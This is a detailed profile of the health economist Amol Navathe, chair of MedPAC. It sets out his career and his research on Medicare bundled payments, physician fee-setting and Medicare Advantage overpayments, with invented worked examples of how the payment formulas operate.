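# Amol Navathe: physician, health economist and Medicare policy adviser

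## Training, posts and the Medicare background

Amol Navathe is a physician and health economist at the University of Pennsylvania. He practises internal medicine, the general medical care of adults, and studies how payment affects what doctors and hospitals do. Since May 2026 he has chaired the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), an independent agency that advises the US Congress on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, chooses MedPAC's members. Navathe's term runs until April 2029 (GAO 2026).

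MedPAC issues two reports a year and comments on proposed regulations, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn professor named chair of congressional Medicare advisory commission* (2026). It does not set prices, and lawmakers can ignore its advice, but the people who write Medicare's rules listen to its chair. Navathe took that post four months after publishing proposals for how Medicare should pay for clinical AI.

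### How Medicare pays for care

Medicare covers people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. President Lyndon Johnson signed it into law in 1965 together with Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the federal health department, runs Medicare. It pays the bills, writes the detailed payment rules and tests new ways of paying. CMS expects health care to make up more than 20 percent of the US economy by 2033 (The Pennsylvania Gazette, 2026).

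Traditional Medicare pays on a fee-for-service basis, with a separate fee for each visit, test or procedure. Doctors earn more by providing more services, whether or not the extra services help the patient, and earn nothing for useful work that has no fee.

Medicare sets fees for doctors' services using a price list called the physician fee schedule. CMS gives each service points for the doctor's time and skill, the costs of running the practice and malpractice insurance. It adjusts the points for local costs and multiplies the total by a dollar amount. A service that takes longer or needs more equipment therefore has a higher fee. The formula does not include how much the service helps the patient, and Navathe's later argument about AI starts from that omission.

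People can choose a private Medicare Advantage plan instead of traditional Medicare. Medicare pays the plan a monthly sum for each member, and the plan covers the member's care. This reverses the incentive in traditional Medicare, because a plan gains when its members use less care. If the sum were the same for everyone, plans would lose money on sick people and try to avoid them. Medicare therefore uses risk adjustment, which means it pays more for members whose records show more illness.

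Risk adjustment also gives plans a reason to record as many diagnoses as they can. Rachel Werner, a physician and economist at Penn, told The Pennsylvania Gazette that insurers make their members look sicker than they are, a practice known as upcoding, and that the government overpays as a result. Her colleague Aaron Schwartz said Medicare Advantage costs the government 14 percent more per person than traditional Medicare. Sachin Jain, who runs the insurer SCAN, and Cheryl Damberg of the think tank RAND stressed that members get lower premiums, a cap on out-of-pocket spending, and extra benefits. Both accounts can be true, since some of the extra public money may pay for the extra benefits, though the 14 percent figure does not show how much.

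### Training in engineering, economics and medicine

Navathe took a degree in electrical engineering and economic systems at Stanford in 2001, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), and then worked for a digital imaging start-up and the consultancy McKinsey. In 2003 he entered a National Institutes of Health programme that supports students through both a medical degree and a doctorate. He completed his doctorate in health care management and economics at Penn's Wharton School in 2008 and his medical degree at Penn's Perelman School of Medicine in 2010.

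In a June 2026 interview with The Daily Pennsylvanian, he said he combined the fields because doctors' decisions shape so much of health care, but few doctors receive training in the economics behind it. He spent the early part of his career getting that training.

His doctoral adviser was Mark Pauly, one of the founders of American health economics. In a 1968 paper, Pauly argued that full insurance changes how people behave, an effect economists call moral hazard, and that some medical expenses should therefore stay uninsured. The paper prompted a long line of research on what patients do when care costs them little or nothing. Navathe mostly studies the doctors and hospitals that receive the payment. Pauly also did policy work before Navathe, at the Prospective Payment Assessment Commission, a forerunner of MedPAC.

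Navathe was already working for the federal government by the time he finished medical school, and did not begin his internship at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston until 2011. He was a resident there from 2012 to 2014, held a clinical fellowship at Harvard Medical School over the same period, and became board certified in internal medicine in 2014.

### Government, consulting and companies

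In 2008 he coordinated a regional team for the Obama campaign's health policy committee and held a fellowship at the White House Council of Economic Advisers. From 2009 to 2011 he was a medical officer and senior programme manager in the Office of the Secretary at the Department of Health and Human Services. He worked on comparative effectiveness research, which tests existing treatments against one another. Regulators often approve a drug because it beats a placebo, which leaves doctors and insurers not knowing which of two approved treatments works better. The federal programme he helped to manage was worth $1 billion, according to Wharton Executive Education's *Amol S. Navathe, MD, PhD*.

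He also sat on the board of the Multi-Payer Claims Database, a joint project of the department and the data company OptumInsight. Claims are the bills that doctors and hospitals send to insurers, and researchers who study payment depend on them. Navathe gives his dates on the board as 2011–2013, while SCAN Health Plan gave them as 2010–2014.

Navathe took on two other roles during his residency. In 2012 he became founding co-editor-in-chief of *Health Care: The Journal of Delivery Science and Innovation*, a journal about how health systems organise care. In 2013 he became a managing director at the consultancy Navigant, where he led its work with academic medical centres, its analytics services and a practice that advised on getting better results for the money. He left Navigant in 2015. Some profiles, including Penn LDI's *Amol Navathe, MD, PhD*, still call him the journal's co-editor-in-chief,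 but according to his CV he gave up the editorship in 2024 and became co-chair of the editorial board.

His best-documented company is Embedded Healthcare, which he founded with Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and bioethicist at Penn, and the physician Simeon Schwartz. Navathe dates his involvement to 2017. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Clarify Health acquires Embedded Healthcare to use behavioral economics for value-based care*, the company spun out of Penn in 2019, so the founders may have worked on it for two years before then.

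The company gave doctors data and financial incentives meant to steer them towards cheaper choices of equal quality. For example, Medicare and many private insurers pay considerably more for the same elective procedure in a hospital-owned facility than in a doctor's own office, so doing it in the office can save money without changing the treatment.

Clarify Health, an analytics firm, bought the company in 2022. Clarify claimed in its announcement that the product had changed 10 percent of physicians' decisions in under nine months and cut the cost of care by tens of thousands of dollars per physician. It did not describe the study's design or what it compared those physicians with, so the numbers are best read as a seller's claim. Navathe stayed on as an adviser and still held that role in January 2025, when he was also an observer on Clarify's board. Otter Health, a second company that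 applies behavioural economics to the cost and quality of care, is missing from his January 2025 CV but appears in later biographies, which suggests a more recent start.

Analysis Group, an economics consulting firm, announced Navathe as an affiliate while he was still an assistant professor, in 2022 at the latest. In *Amol Navathe*, the firm offers him to clients as an expert on payment models and the use of machine learning in clinical decisions. He has advised Singapore's health ministry since 2018, at first on capitation, in which a provider receives a fixed sum per patient. He has also advised France's national bundled payment programme and Australia's hospital pricing authority.

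Two of his board seats bear directly on his present job because both organisations offer Medicare Advantage plans, as GAO pointed out in its appointment notice. In 2023 he joined the board of the SCAN Group, which runs one of the country's largest not-for-profit Medicare Advantage plans, and in 2025 he joined the board of the Hawaii Medical Service Association. He had already served unpaid for several years on the board of one of the Hawaii insurer's subsidiaries.

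Navathe no longer holds either seat, according to Penn LDI. AcademyHealth, a professional society for health services researchers, still listed him on both boards in a biography written after his term as MedPAC's vice chair ended in 2025, so he left them that year or later. For about two years, then, he helped govern an insurer while serving on the commission that reviews what Medicare pays such insurers. He is not the only commissioner with ties to the industry. The law requires MedPAC to draw on a broad range of expertise, and its new vice chair, Gregory Poulsen, is an executive of a health system that has offered its own Medicare Advantage plan. Commissioners can learn from such experience how plans respond to payment rules, but the seats are also relevant when weighing Navathe's views on Medicare Advantage.

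### Posts at Penn

Navathe returned to Penn as an adjunct in 2014. He became an assistant professor of medical ethics and health policy in 2015, an associate professor in 2022 and a full professor in 2024. He has held a second appointment at Wharton since 2022. Web profiles that call him an assistant or associate professor are out of date.

Sources also disagree about his hospital because they date from different times. He joined the staff of the Philadelphia VA Medical Center, which treats military veterans, in 2014 and was still there in January 2025. AcademyHealth's biography, from between his two terms as a MedPAC officer, placed him at Penn Presbyterian Medical Center, as did Analysis Group (2026) in June 2026. He therefore moved between January 2025 and May 2026 to Penn Presbyterian, his current hospital.

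He has done much of his research through centres that bring together the medical school and Wharton. The oldest is the Leonard Davis Institute of Health Economics, founded in 1967, where he has been a senior fellow since 2015. Since 2018 he has co-directed the Healthcare Transformation Institute with Emanuel, his partner in Embedded Healthcare. Emanuel advised the White House on health policy from 2009 to 2011 and helped draft the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that extended insurance coverage.

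The Healthcare Transformation Institute describes its work as developing and testing payment models, incentives and technologies that change how physicians behave, then sharing what works with health systems, insurers and government. Its projects included bundled payments, capitation for primary care, reports that give physicians feedback on their practice, and end-of-life care, according to the University of Pennsylvania's job advertisement *Associate Professor Health Policy/Health Care Transformation Institute (HTI)* (2023). Embedded Healthcare, a commercial venture, grew out of the same institute.

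In 2017 Navathe became associate director of the Center for Health Incentives and Behavioral Economics (CHIBE). Behavioural economics studies how people make decisions, including how habit, comparison with colleagues and fear of loss influence them. This matters to payment researchers because two bonuses of equal value may have different effects, depending on when and how the doctor receives them. Kevin Volpp, the centre's founding director, had worked with Navathe since at least 2007, when the two won a conference prize for a joint abstract. Volpp's projects include a redesign of primary care payment across Hawaii, according to the PAIR Center's *Kevin Volpp*. In 2019 Navathe presented results on quality and spending under a new payment system there.

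He first set up a research group within CHIBE called the Payment Insights Team. In CHIBE's *Dr. Amol Navathe Launches Payment Insights Team*, he said its aim was to make health care payment "evidence-based and equitable". Its projects already included predictive analytics, software that uses patient data to estimate the chance of a diagnosis or outcome.

The Parity Center, which he founded in 2023 and still directs, pursues the equity half of that aim. Austin Kilaru, an emergency physician and the centre's deputy director, said in CHIBE's *What is the Parity Center?* that its purpose is to find out how payment policies create barriers to equal care, and whether payment reforms narrow or widen the gaps between groups of patients. One project, funded by the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, is meant to define which hospitals and doctors make up the country's safety net, so that policymakers can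 direct support to them.

Another deals with unfairness in risk adjustment. A formula based on recorded diagnoses sets payments too low for people who rarely get to see a doctor, because it doesn't count their undiagnosed illnesses. Kilaru's colleagues are looking for ways to count social needs alongside clinical ones. They have also returned to bundled payments, the subject that made the group known, to study who gains and who loses when Medicare pays one price for a whole episode of care.

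## Research on bundled payments and physician fees

A bundled payment sets one target price for all the care in an episode, such as a hip replacement and the recovery after it. In 1984 the surgeon Denton Cooley, of the Texas Heart Institute, began charging a flat fee for heart bypass operations, covering both the hospital and the doctors. His average charge was $13,800, while Medicare paid more than $24,500, according to *Using decision trees to determine participation in bundled payments in sepsis cases*. Medicare began its large test in 2013 with Bundled Payments for Care Improvement (BPCI), a voluntary programme for hospitals and physician groups. Most of Navathe's best-known results come from this programme.

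### How a bundle works

An episode usually starts with a hospital admission for a particular operation or illness and ends 30, 60 or 90 days after the patient leaves hospital. Nearly all the care in that period counts towards the total, including the hospital stay, doctors' fees, rehabilitation, home nursing and any return to hospital.

In the most popular version of BPCI, Medicare paid its usual fees as the bills came in, rather than a lump sum, and later compared the total with a target, as *Similar Cost Savings of Bundled Payment Initiatives* explains. CMS based the target on the past cost of similar cases, less a small discount that Medicare kept. A hospital whose patients cost less than the target received the difference as a bonus, and one whose patients cost more had to pay Medicare back.

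In an example with invented figures, a hospital replaces 100 hips a year. A patient who recovers in a nursing facility costs Medicare $29,000 over 90 days, and one who goes straight home with visits from a nurse and a physiotherapist costs $19,000. Half the patients used to go to a facility, so the average was $24,000. CMS takes off 3 percent and sets the target at $23,280. The hospital then prepares patients better for going home, and only 30 of the 100 need a facility.

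| Invented figures for 100 patients | Before the bundle | Under the bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who go to a facility | 50 | 30 |
| Patients who go home | 50 | 70 |
| Medicare's usual fees | $2,400,000 | $2,200,000 |
| Target for all 100 | none | $2,328,000 |
| Bonus to the hospital | none | $128,000 |
| Medicare's total cost | $2,400,000 | $2,328,000 |

The hospital earns $128,000 and Medicare saves $72,000. If the hospital had changed nothing, it would have owed Medicare that $72,000. The invented prices are close to real ones. Half of Medicare's knee replacement episodes cost less than about $23,800 over 90 days, according to the review *Beyond the Surgical Bill*.

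Medicare pays the hospital a fixed sum for a joint replacement stay whatever the implant costs, so the hospital keeps any discount from the manufacturer, and the discount doesn't show up in the bundled payment settlement. Surgeons choose the implant but have little reason to care about its price under ordinary fees. BPCI let hospitals share their gains with surgeons, which gave surgeons a reason to consider the price.

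The design could also go wrong in at least three ways. A hospital that beats the target earns a bonus on every case, so it might operate on people who could have managed without surgery. It might avoid patients who are likely to cost a lot, such as people who took opioids before a knee replacement, whose costs after leaving hospital were about 70 percent higher, according to the same review. Or it might send home patients who needed care in a facility, hoping that they won't be readmitted within 90 days.

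### What Navathe found

Navathe's first prominent study of bundled payments, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2017, followed 3,942 joint replacement patients from 2008 to 2015 at Baptist Health System, a group of five hospitals in San Antonio. For patients without complications, the average cost of an episode fell by about a fifth, from $26,785 to $21,208. Cheaper implants and lower spending on care after discharge each accounted for about half of the hospitals' own savings. Readmissions and emergency visits fell slightly, and the patients were about as sick as before.

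This is a large saving, but it comes from one enthusiastic health system that had joined another Medicare experiment before BPCI began. Hospitals everywhere were learning to send joint replacement patients home sooner in those years, so some of the saving would probably have happened anyway. To separate the effect of the bundle from this trend, researchers need to compare participants with similar hospitals that did not take part. The usual method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at the comparison hospitals from the change at the participants.

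In a 2018 *JAMA* study, Navathe and his colleagues examined whether bundled payments led to more operations. Using records of about 1.7 million Medicare patients, they compared whole local markets, since a hospital can gain patients from its neighbours without anyone having an unnecessary operation. The number of joint replacements grew by about 0.3 percentage points more in markets with a hospital in Medicare's Bundled Payments for Care Improvement (BPCI) programme, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 20 patient characteristics the team checked, participation was associated with a change in only one, with participating hospitals treating somewhat fewer people who had previously stayed in a nursing facility.

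That one exception matters because earlier nursing facility stays predict later ones. The team returned to joint replacement in *Health Affairs* in 2020 with three years of data and estimated that patient selection accounted for 27 percent of the savings. The national programme's savings were modest, and smaller than Baptist's. Spending per episode fell 1.6 percent more at participating hospitals than elsewhere, with no difference in quality, and the hospitals that joined early produced most of the savings. On a $24,000 episode, 1.6 percent is $384, or about $280 without the effect of patient selection.

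Bundled payments are harder to apply to medical conditions than to surgery. A surgeon can plan a hip replacement, but patients with heart failure or pneumonia arrive unplanned, often with several other illnesses, and the hospital has less control over what happens to them afterwards. In the *BMJ* in 2020, Joshua Rolnick, Navathe and colleagues compared 226 BPCI hospitals with 700 others over three years, for heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia and chronic lung disease. Spending fell about 1.2 percent more at the BPCI hospitals, mostly because patients used less institutional care after discharge, and death rates did not diverge. Other research on medical bundles has had mixed results, while surgical bundles, especially in orthopaedics, have consistently saved money, according to *Physician and Hospital Performance in Medicare's Updated Bundled-Payment Model for Joint Replacement*.

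Hospitals in bundled payment schemes may also belong to an accountable care organisation, a group of doctors and hospitals that shares in the savings if its patients' total yearly costs stay low. A hospital in both schemes might save more because the incentives add up, or no more because it had already made the easy savings. Liao, Emanuel and colleagues (2019), with Navathe as senior author, examined this in *Association of Bundled Payments for Joint Replacement Surgery and Patient Outcomes*, using records of 483,008 patients. Episode spending changed no more at hospitals in both schemes than at hospitals with bundles alone. But the hospitals in both schemes reduced length of stay and home health care by more, and their patients had more outpatient follow-up.

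### Physician groups, volunteers and bonuses

Either a hospital or a physician group can take responsibility for a bundle. Hospitals have the staff and capital to manage recovery, but the surgeon decides who has an operation and strongly influences where the patient goes next. In the successor programme, BPCI Advanced, physician groups did slightly better. *Physician and Hospital Performance* covered 846,529 joint replacement patients and found that spending fell by $855 more per patient at participating groups than at other groups, and by $613 more at participating hospitals than at other hospitals. The gap is suggestive at best, because groups and hospitals volunteered separately and may have differed from the start.

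Joynt Maddox, Orav and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Physician Group Practice Participation in Bundled Payments With Patient Selection*, matched 91 orthopaedic groups in BPCI with 169 similar groups outside it. Medicare's payments per episode fell from $18,257 to $15,320 in the BPCI groups and from $17,927 to $16,170 in the others. The drop without bundled payments, about $1,760, was 60 percent as large as the $2,940 drop in the BPCI groups. Readmissions fell more in the BPCI groups, which is some reassurance that they weren't skimping on care.

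Bonuses can use up the savings because the fall also occurred at practices outside the programme. If the invented hospital in the earlier example would have sent the extra 20 patients home even without a bundle, Medicare would have paid $2,200,000. With the bundle it pays $2,328,000 for the same care, a loss of $128,000. This loss does not appear in studies that count only the usual fees. CMS's evaluators also counted the bonuses, and concluded that Medicare lost money on the main version of BPCI even though the cost of care had fallen.

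In a 2018 comparison in *Health Affairs*, Navathe's team found that hospitals in a voluntary bundled payment programme were larger and did more joint replacements than those in a mandatory one. Hospitals can see roughly how their costs compare with the target before they volunteer, so those already below it can collect a bonus without changing anything, and those far above it stay out. CMS can lower the targets, but then volunteers leave. *Outpatient physical therapy bundled payment models are feasible for total hip arthroplasty* (Stock, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) reports that participation dropped because hospitals and practices struggled to meet ever lower targets.

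In 2016, CMS avoided self-selection by choosing metropolitan areas at random and requiring most hospitals there to join a joint replacement bundle. Amy Finkelstein and colleagues analysed the first year as a randomised trial in a 2018 *JAMA* paper. The share of patients going to institutional care after surgery was 2.9 percentage points lower in the chosen areas, but total Medicare spending did not clearly fall. This is better evidence than any comparison of volunteers, including Navathe's, and it supports his finding on rehabilitation more than his finding on savings.

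Making bundled payment mandatory has a drawback, because it includes hospitals that start from a worse position. *Association of the Mandatory Medicare Bundled Payment With Joint Replacement Outcomes* (Kim, Meath and colleagues, 2019) covered 1,165 hospitals and 768,224 patients. Hospitals with many disadvantaged patients reduced spending by about as much as other hospitals, but they had to make larger cuts to earn a bonus, and fewer of them got one.

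### Medicare's bundles in 2026

The two large earlier programmes have ended, the mandatory joint replacement bundle in 2024 and BPCI Advanced in 2025. Their replacement, the Transforming Episode Accountability Model (TEAM), began on 1 January 2026 and runs for five years. It is mandatory for more than 700 hospitals in 188 areas that CMS selected.

TEAM covers five kinds of surgery: joint replacement, repair of hip and thigh fractures, spinal fusion, heart bypass and major bowel operations. It leaves out medical conditions, where the evidence is weaker. An episode lasts until 30 days after discharge, so a hospital no longer bears the cost of problems that appear in the second or third month. CMS sets targets from regional spending, subtracts a discount of 1.5 or 2 percent and adjusts the bonus or penalty for quality.

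Its rules respond to several of the problems above. Hospitals that would lose money cannot stay out, and because targets are regional, a hospital's own past savings lower its next target less directly. CMS also adjusts targets for patients' social and economic circumstances and lets hospitals avoid penalties in the first year, or for three years if they treat many poor patients. It is unknown whether these allowances are large enough, and CMS will not settle the first year's accounts until 2027.

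### The trouble with physician fees

Even under TEAM, Medicare pays the usual fees first and settles up later, so the fee for each service still affects what doctors choose to do. The physician fee schedule sets prices for more than 10,000 services, according to *Fixing Medicare Physician Payments* by CRFB, a budget research group in Washington. Medicare pays about $90 billion a year under the schedule. *Why the Medicare physician fee schedule misvalues fee levels* reports that the schedule influences more than $1 trillion of spending because private insurers and state Medicaid programmes copy its prices.

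According to the same article, CMS relies on a 32-member committee of the American Medical Association when it sets the prices. Medical specialty societies appoint 22 of the members. The committee surveys doctors about the work involved in services they perform, so the respondents have a financial interest in the fees being set.

Navathe's objection applies even if the surveys are accurate. Difficult services earn high fees "even if they don't produce any meaningful health value to a patient", he said in Penn LDI's *New Plan Could Reshape Medicare Doctor Payments* (2026). Sherry Glied, an economist at New York University, compared this way of setting fees to the labour theory of value, the doctrine that a thing is worth the work that went into it.

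One argument for paying for inputs is that doctors will stop providing a service if the fee doesn't cover its cost, however much it helps. In *Physician Payment Issues*, a set of slides for a conference talk, Navathe (2025) acknowledged that paying for inputs is "not necessarily a bad thing". He proposed considering value alongside costs and keeping the existing fee schedule as the starting point.

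### Setting fees by what full-risk doctors do

Measuring the value of thousands of services is difficult because clinical trials exist for only some of them. Navathe's team proposed a shortcut in *JAMA Health Forum* in October 2026. Some medical groups have full-risk contracts with Medicare Advantage plans, under which they receive a set sum for their patients and bear the cost of their care. Doctors in these groups lose money on a useless scan but gain from a check-up that prevents a hospital stay. The team reasons that Medicare probably pays too much for a service if these doctors use it less than fee-for-service doctors do, and too little if they use it more.

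Navathe, Aaron Schwartz, Timothy Bulat and colleagues compared the use of 1,271 services among about 1.7 million members of Humana, a large Medicare Advantage insurer. Patients under full-risk contracts used less of 74 percent of the services and more of the other 26 percent. The services they used less included complex office visits, imaging, cataract operations and joint replacements. They tended to use more of the preventive and diagnostic services that primary care doctors provide.

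The team raises or lowers each fee according to the difference in use, then rescales all the fees so that Medicare's total spending stays the same. The slides do not give the exact formula, but a simple example with invented figures illustrates the method, assuming each fee changes by the same percentage as use. Suppose Medicare pays for 1,000 primary care visits at $100 and 200 MRI scans at $300, for a total of $160,000. If full-risk doctors provide 10 percent more visits and 20 percent fewer scans, the fees become $110 and $240, and the total at the old volumes drops to $158,000. Multiplying both fees by 160/158 restores the total and makes the fees about $111 for a visit and $243 for a scan.

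With Penn LDI's help, Navathe asked seven health policy experts to test the plan. All seven praised its originality, and Melinda Buntin of Johns Hopkins said she had recommended the article to many people. One of them, Ezekiel Emanuel, runs an institute with Navathe and founded a company with him, so his praise counts for less. Several experts doubted that the data were complete or questioned the model's assumptions.

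The experts' main objection was that lower use may reflect either better care or reduced access. A doctor who bears the cost of care saves money by skipping a scan, whether or not the patient needs it, and the data on use look the same. Cataract surgery, for example, reliably restores sight. If full-risk patients have fewer cataract operations, some may be waiting longer, and a formula that then cut the fee would spread the shortage to traditional Medicare. The experts recommended adding data on patients' outcomes and access to care, which would help but would also bring back much of the measurement that the shortcut was meant to avoid.

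The team's own research raises a second difficulty. Penn LDI's *Reaching Across the Aisle to Lower Health Care Costs* describes a November 2025 study that Schwartz led and Navathe co-wrote. It compared 658 organisations that moved from fee-for-service to contracts with bonuses only, and 114 that went on to full risk, with 3,385 whose contracts stayed the same. Care barely changed, and the 26 measures of low-value care showed no significant fall overall. Emergency visits fell by 8 percent and unnecessary heart stress tests by 12 percent, but only in the organisations that moved to bonuses.

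If taking on risk changes care so little, the differences in the fee study may come mostly from which groups accept full risk and which patients they have. The study compares groups at one time instead of following them as their contracts change. The team reweighted the patients to make the two sides alike, but this can only correct for differences that the records capture. The 2025 study does not settle the matter either, since most of its full-risk contracts dated from 2019 or later and its measures covered far fewer services. Medicare could still copy the habits of efficient groups without knowing what made them efficient, but it would need more than a full-risk contract as evidence that they are efficient.

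The estimates have also changed. In the November 2025 slides, which used data from 2015 to 2019, full-risk patients used less of 62 percent of 1,273 services and more of the other 38 percent. In the published version, those shares are 74 and 26 percent, a net shift of roughly 150 services from a fee increase to a fee cut. A specialty society facing fee cuts would certainly point this out, and might add that the slides disclose research grants from Humana.

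The proposal came while CMS was looking for ideas. In July 2026 the agency asked for comments on how it defines and values doctors' services, according to Hananoki, Bucshon and Franco's *CMS Issues CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026). In November it finalized 2027 payment rates that are 2.31 percent lower on average for most physicians, mainly because a temporary increase from Congress expires. According to KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026), policymakers are increasingly interested in broader reform, which Congress may take up in its next session. A budget-neutral plan would further reduce payments to some doctors who already face a cut.

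## Service on the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission

If Congress takes up physician fees, it will probably ask MedPAC for advice. Congress created the commission in 1997, and the head of the GAO appoints its 17 members and picks the chair and vice chair, according to Penn LDI. Members serve part-time, usually for three-year terms, and many work for organisations that Medicare pays. In September 2026 they included doctors, economists, a nurse, a pharmacist and an insurer's actuary.

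Staff do most of the research. They present their findings at public meetings, where members question them and ask for further work. Finished studies go to Congress in the March and June reports, and the March report also makes recommendations on payment rates for the following year. These recommendations are non-binding, and MedPAC's influence depends on lawmakers trusting its numbers. MedPAC does not take sides on bills, as its executive director, Paul Masi, told a House subcommittee in testimony InsuranceNewsNet republished as *House Energy & Commerce Subcommittee Issues Testimony From Medicare Payment Advisory Commission*.

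### From commissioner to chair

GAO first appointed Navathe to the commission on 23 May 2019, when he was an assistant professor. He served as an ordinary commissioner for three years, then as vice chair from 2022 to 2025 under the Harvard economist Michael Chernew. In May 2025 GAO made Betty Rambur, a professor of nursing, vice chair. Navathe then spent a year off the commission, and MedPAC's *Public Meeting* (2025), from that September, does not list him as a member. He returned as chair on 22 May 2026 and ran his first public meeting on 3 September.

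The work Navathe links most closely to his vice-chairmanship concerns the safety net, the hospitals and clinicians who treat many poor patients. He told Horvath (2026), in *Penn health economist on shaping Medicare's future*, that this work drew on research into how rural patients, and people with both Medicare and Medicaid, seek care. In March 2023 the commission recommended adding $2 billion to Medicare's safety-net funding for hospitals and distributing the money through a new index that takes account of how many low-income Medicare patients each hospital treats. It also recommended raising fees for treating low-income patients by 15 percent for primary care clinicians and 5 percent for other clinicians. Commissioners vote on recommendations together, so it is hard to say how much Navathe influenced these.

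### His own proposals to the Senate

Navathe's personal views are easier to find in two statements he gave to the Senate in 2024, one to the Budget Committee on 6 March (*Achieving Health Efficiency through Primary Care*) and one to the Finance Committee on 11 April (*Bolstering Chronic Care through Medicare Physician Payment*). He begins both by saying that he does not speak for MedPAC.

Navathe told the Finance Committee that Medicare pays for visits and procedures, while people with several chronic illnesses need someone to coordinate their care. More than a third of Medicare patients saw five or more physicians in 2019. CMS had tried to pay for coordination by adding billing codes, which he called "death by a thousand codes". Billing for a visit costs a practice about $20, and CMS had at first proposed paying $15 for a short remote check-in, so the practice would have lost money by billing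 for it.

Navathe proposed paying primary care doctors a fixed monthly sum for each patient, plus fees for some services. He estimated that the fee schedule leaves out a quarter of their work. The monthly sum would pay for that work, and the fees would give doctors a reason to keep seeing patients. He wanted CMS to start with its accountable care organisations, and Congress to give it the authority to expand the payments nationwide.

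Navathe's best evidence came from Hawaii, where the state's largest insurer switched most primary care pay to monthly payments. Blood pressure control among patients with diabetes improved by 2.7 percent more than in a comparison group. He helped run the study of this change and disclosed grants from the insurer. He also cited two national Medicare programmes in which emergency visits and hospital admissions were about 2 percent lower. Neither programme saved Medicare money overall once evaluators counted the extra payments to practices. Bonuses had caused the same problem in BPCI.

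Navathe warned senators that adjusting fees would not be enough. Medicare had raised fees for office visits by up to 20 percent in 2021, but the gap between what it paid primary care doctors and specialists shrank by only 2 percent. His team's later plan to reset fees is far more drastic, but Medicare would still pay nothing for work that has no fee.

At the same hearing, he did relay one of the commission's positions, that Congress should replace the Merit-based Incentive Payment System, which adjusts doctors' fees according to their performance scores. ACAAI's *Senate Finance Committee holds hearing on Medicare payment reform for chronic care* records the exchange. Two months later, Chernew (2024) wrote to the committee's leaders about physician payment, this time on behalf of MedPAC.

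### Aims and agenda

As chair, Navathe has been more reserved. He told Horvath that his main concern was Medicare's finances, including the cost of new technologies such as AI, and that he hoped for better access to mental health care, but he did not name a reform he wanted passed. To him, success would mean analysis that Congress trusts.

The opening session of Navathe's first meeting was about Medicare's finances, according to MedPAC's transcript, *Public Meeting* (2026). Medicare spent $1.1 trillion in 2024. Its trustees expect the fund that pays for hospital care to fall short in seven years, while the Congressional Budget Office expects it to last fourteen. Once the fund falls short, Medicare could pay only 89 percent of hospital costs.

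Rural Health Information Hub's *MedPAC's Analytic Agenda for the 2026-2027 Meeting Cycle* (2026) lists drug spending, enrolment, quality measurement, rural clinics and hospitals, and Medicare Advantage among the year's topics. Drug spending is urgent because a 2022 law moved costs from patients to Medicare, and spending has risen quickly since 2024. One option is to give drug plans more tools to control this spending, according to AAMC's *MedPAC Provides Context for Medicare Payment Policy, Reviews Part D and MA* (2026).

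Two other studies resemble Navathe's own research. One concerns outpatient surgery centres, which Medicare pays a little over 60 percent of the hospital rate for the same procedure. Staff will examine whether a new centre draws operations away from hospitals or increases the total number. Navathe once studied a similar question, whether bundled payments led to more joint replacements.

The other study compares care after a hospital stay. In 2023, 1.2 percent of people in traditional Medicare used a rehabilitation hospital, compared with 0.4 percent of people in Medicare Advantage. Among those who went to a skilled nursing facility, the median time there was 33 days in traditional Medicare and 20 days in Medicare Advantage. Staff had not yet adjusted for differences between patients, and they warned that lower use could mean efficient care or denied care. The same uncertainty applies to Navathe's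 proposal to set fees by what full-risk doctors do.

### Where the 14 percent comes from

MedPAC estimates that in 2026 Medicare will pay about $76 billion, or 14 percent, more for people in Medicare Advantage than it would if they were in traditional Medicare. Most of the difference comes from errors in risk adjustment.

At the September meeting, the MedPAC analyst Andy Johnson showed how the formula works. A 74-year-old woman who lives at home and does not qualify for Medicaid starts with 0.395 points. CMS adds points for diabetes and vascular disease, both with complications, bringing her score just above 1.0, the national average. Her predicted cost is $10,727 a year. Diabetes alone adds 0.166 points, or roughly $1,750, whether or not the plan spends anything to treat it.

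CMS calculates the points by comparing traditional Medicare enrollees' diagnoses in one year with their spending in the next. This causes two problems when CMS applies the points to private plans.

The first is upcoding. Doctors paid a fee for each service have little reason to record every diagnosis, but Medicare Advantage plans send nurses to assess members at home and hire firms to search old charts for missed conditions. CMS cuts every plan's risk scores by 5.9 percent to compensate, but MedPAC considers that cut too small on average.

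People who join Medicare Advantage plans also tend to cost less to cover than their risk scores predict, which economists call favourable selection. A plan can profit from this even if it records no extra diagnoses. For example, someone with diabetes who needs repeated hospital stays has more reason to avoid a plan that limits the choice of doctors than someone with diabetes who needs only a few check-ups a year. MedPAC measures favourable selection by looking at what people cost in traditional Medicare before they switched.

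Suppose people with a score of 1.00 cost traditional Medicare an average of $10,000 a year. A group with that score joins a plan, but its members are healthier than their records suggest and would have cost $9,100 each. The plan records more diagnoses, which raises their average score to 1.10, and CMS's reduction then lowers it to 1.035.

| Invented figures per member, per year | Amount |
|---|---|
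| Cost if the group had stayed in traditional Medicare | $9,100 |
| Extra because they are healthier than their scores suggest | $900 |
| Extra from added diagnoses, after CMS's reduction | $350 |
| Medicare's payment to the plan | $10,350 |

In this example, Medicare overpays by $1,250, or 14 percent. The example leaves out each plan's bid and local payment limits, which also affect real payments.

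The commission's two headline figures, $76 billion and 14 percent, are consistent. Patil and Socker (2026), in *The Push for Medicare Advantage Transparency*, put Medicare's payments to plans at $615 billion in 2026. Without the extra $76 billion, covering the same people would have cost $539 billion, and $76 billion is 14 percent of that.

The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *New Data Suggests MA Overpayments of $1.2 Trillion Over the Next Decade* extends MedPAC's analysis to 2035 and attributes $730 billion of the overpayments to selection and $470 billion to coding. It also estimates that the overpayments will add $230 billion to premiums, and people in traditional Medicare will pay part of that.

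### The insurers' objections

Insurers' first objection is that the comparison ignores the extra benefits and lower costs that members get. Better Medicare Alliance (2026), a lobby group for Medicare Advantage, made this complaint in January. Chernew and Masi had already answered it in an article quoted in USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry*. They wrote that the estimate is meant to show lawmakers what Medicare spends when someone chooses a plan, and they accepted that some of the extra money pays for better benefits.

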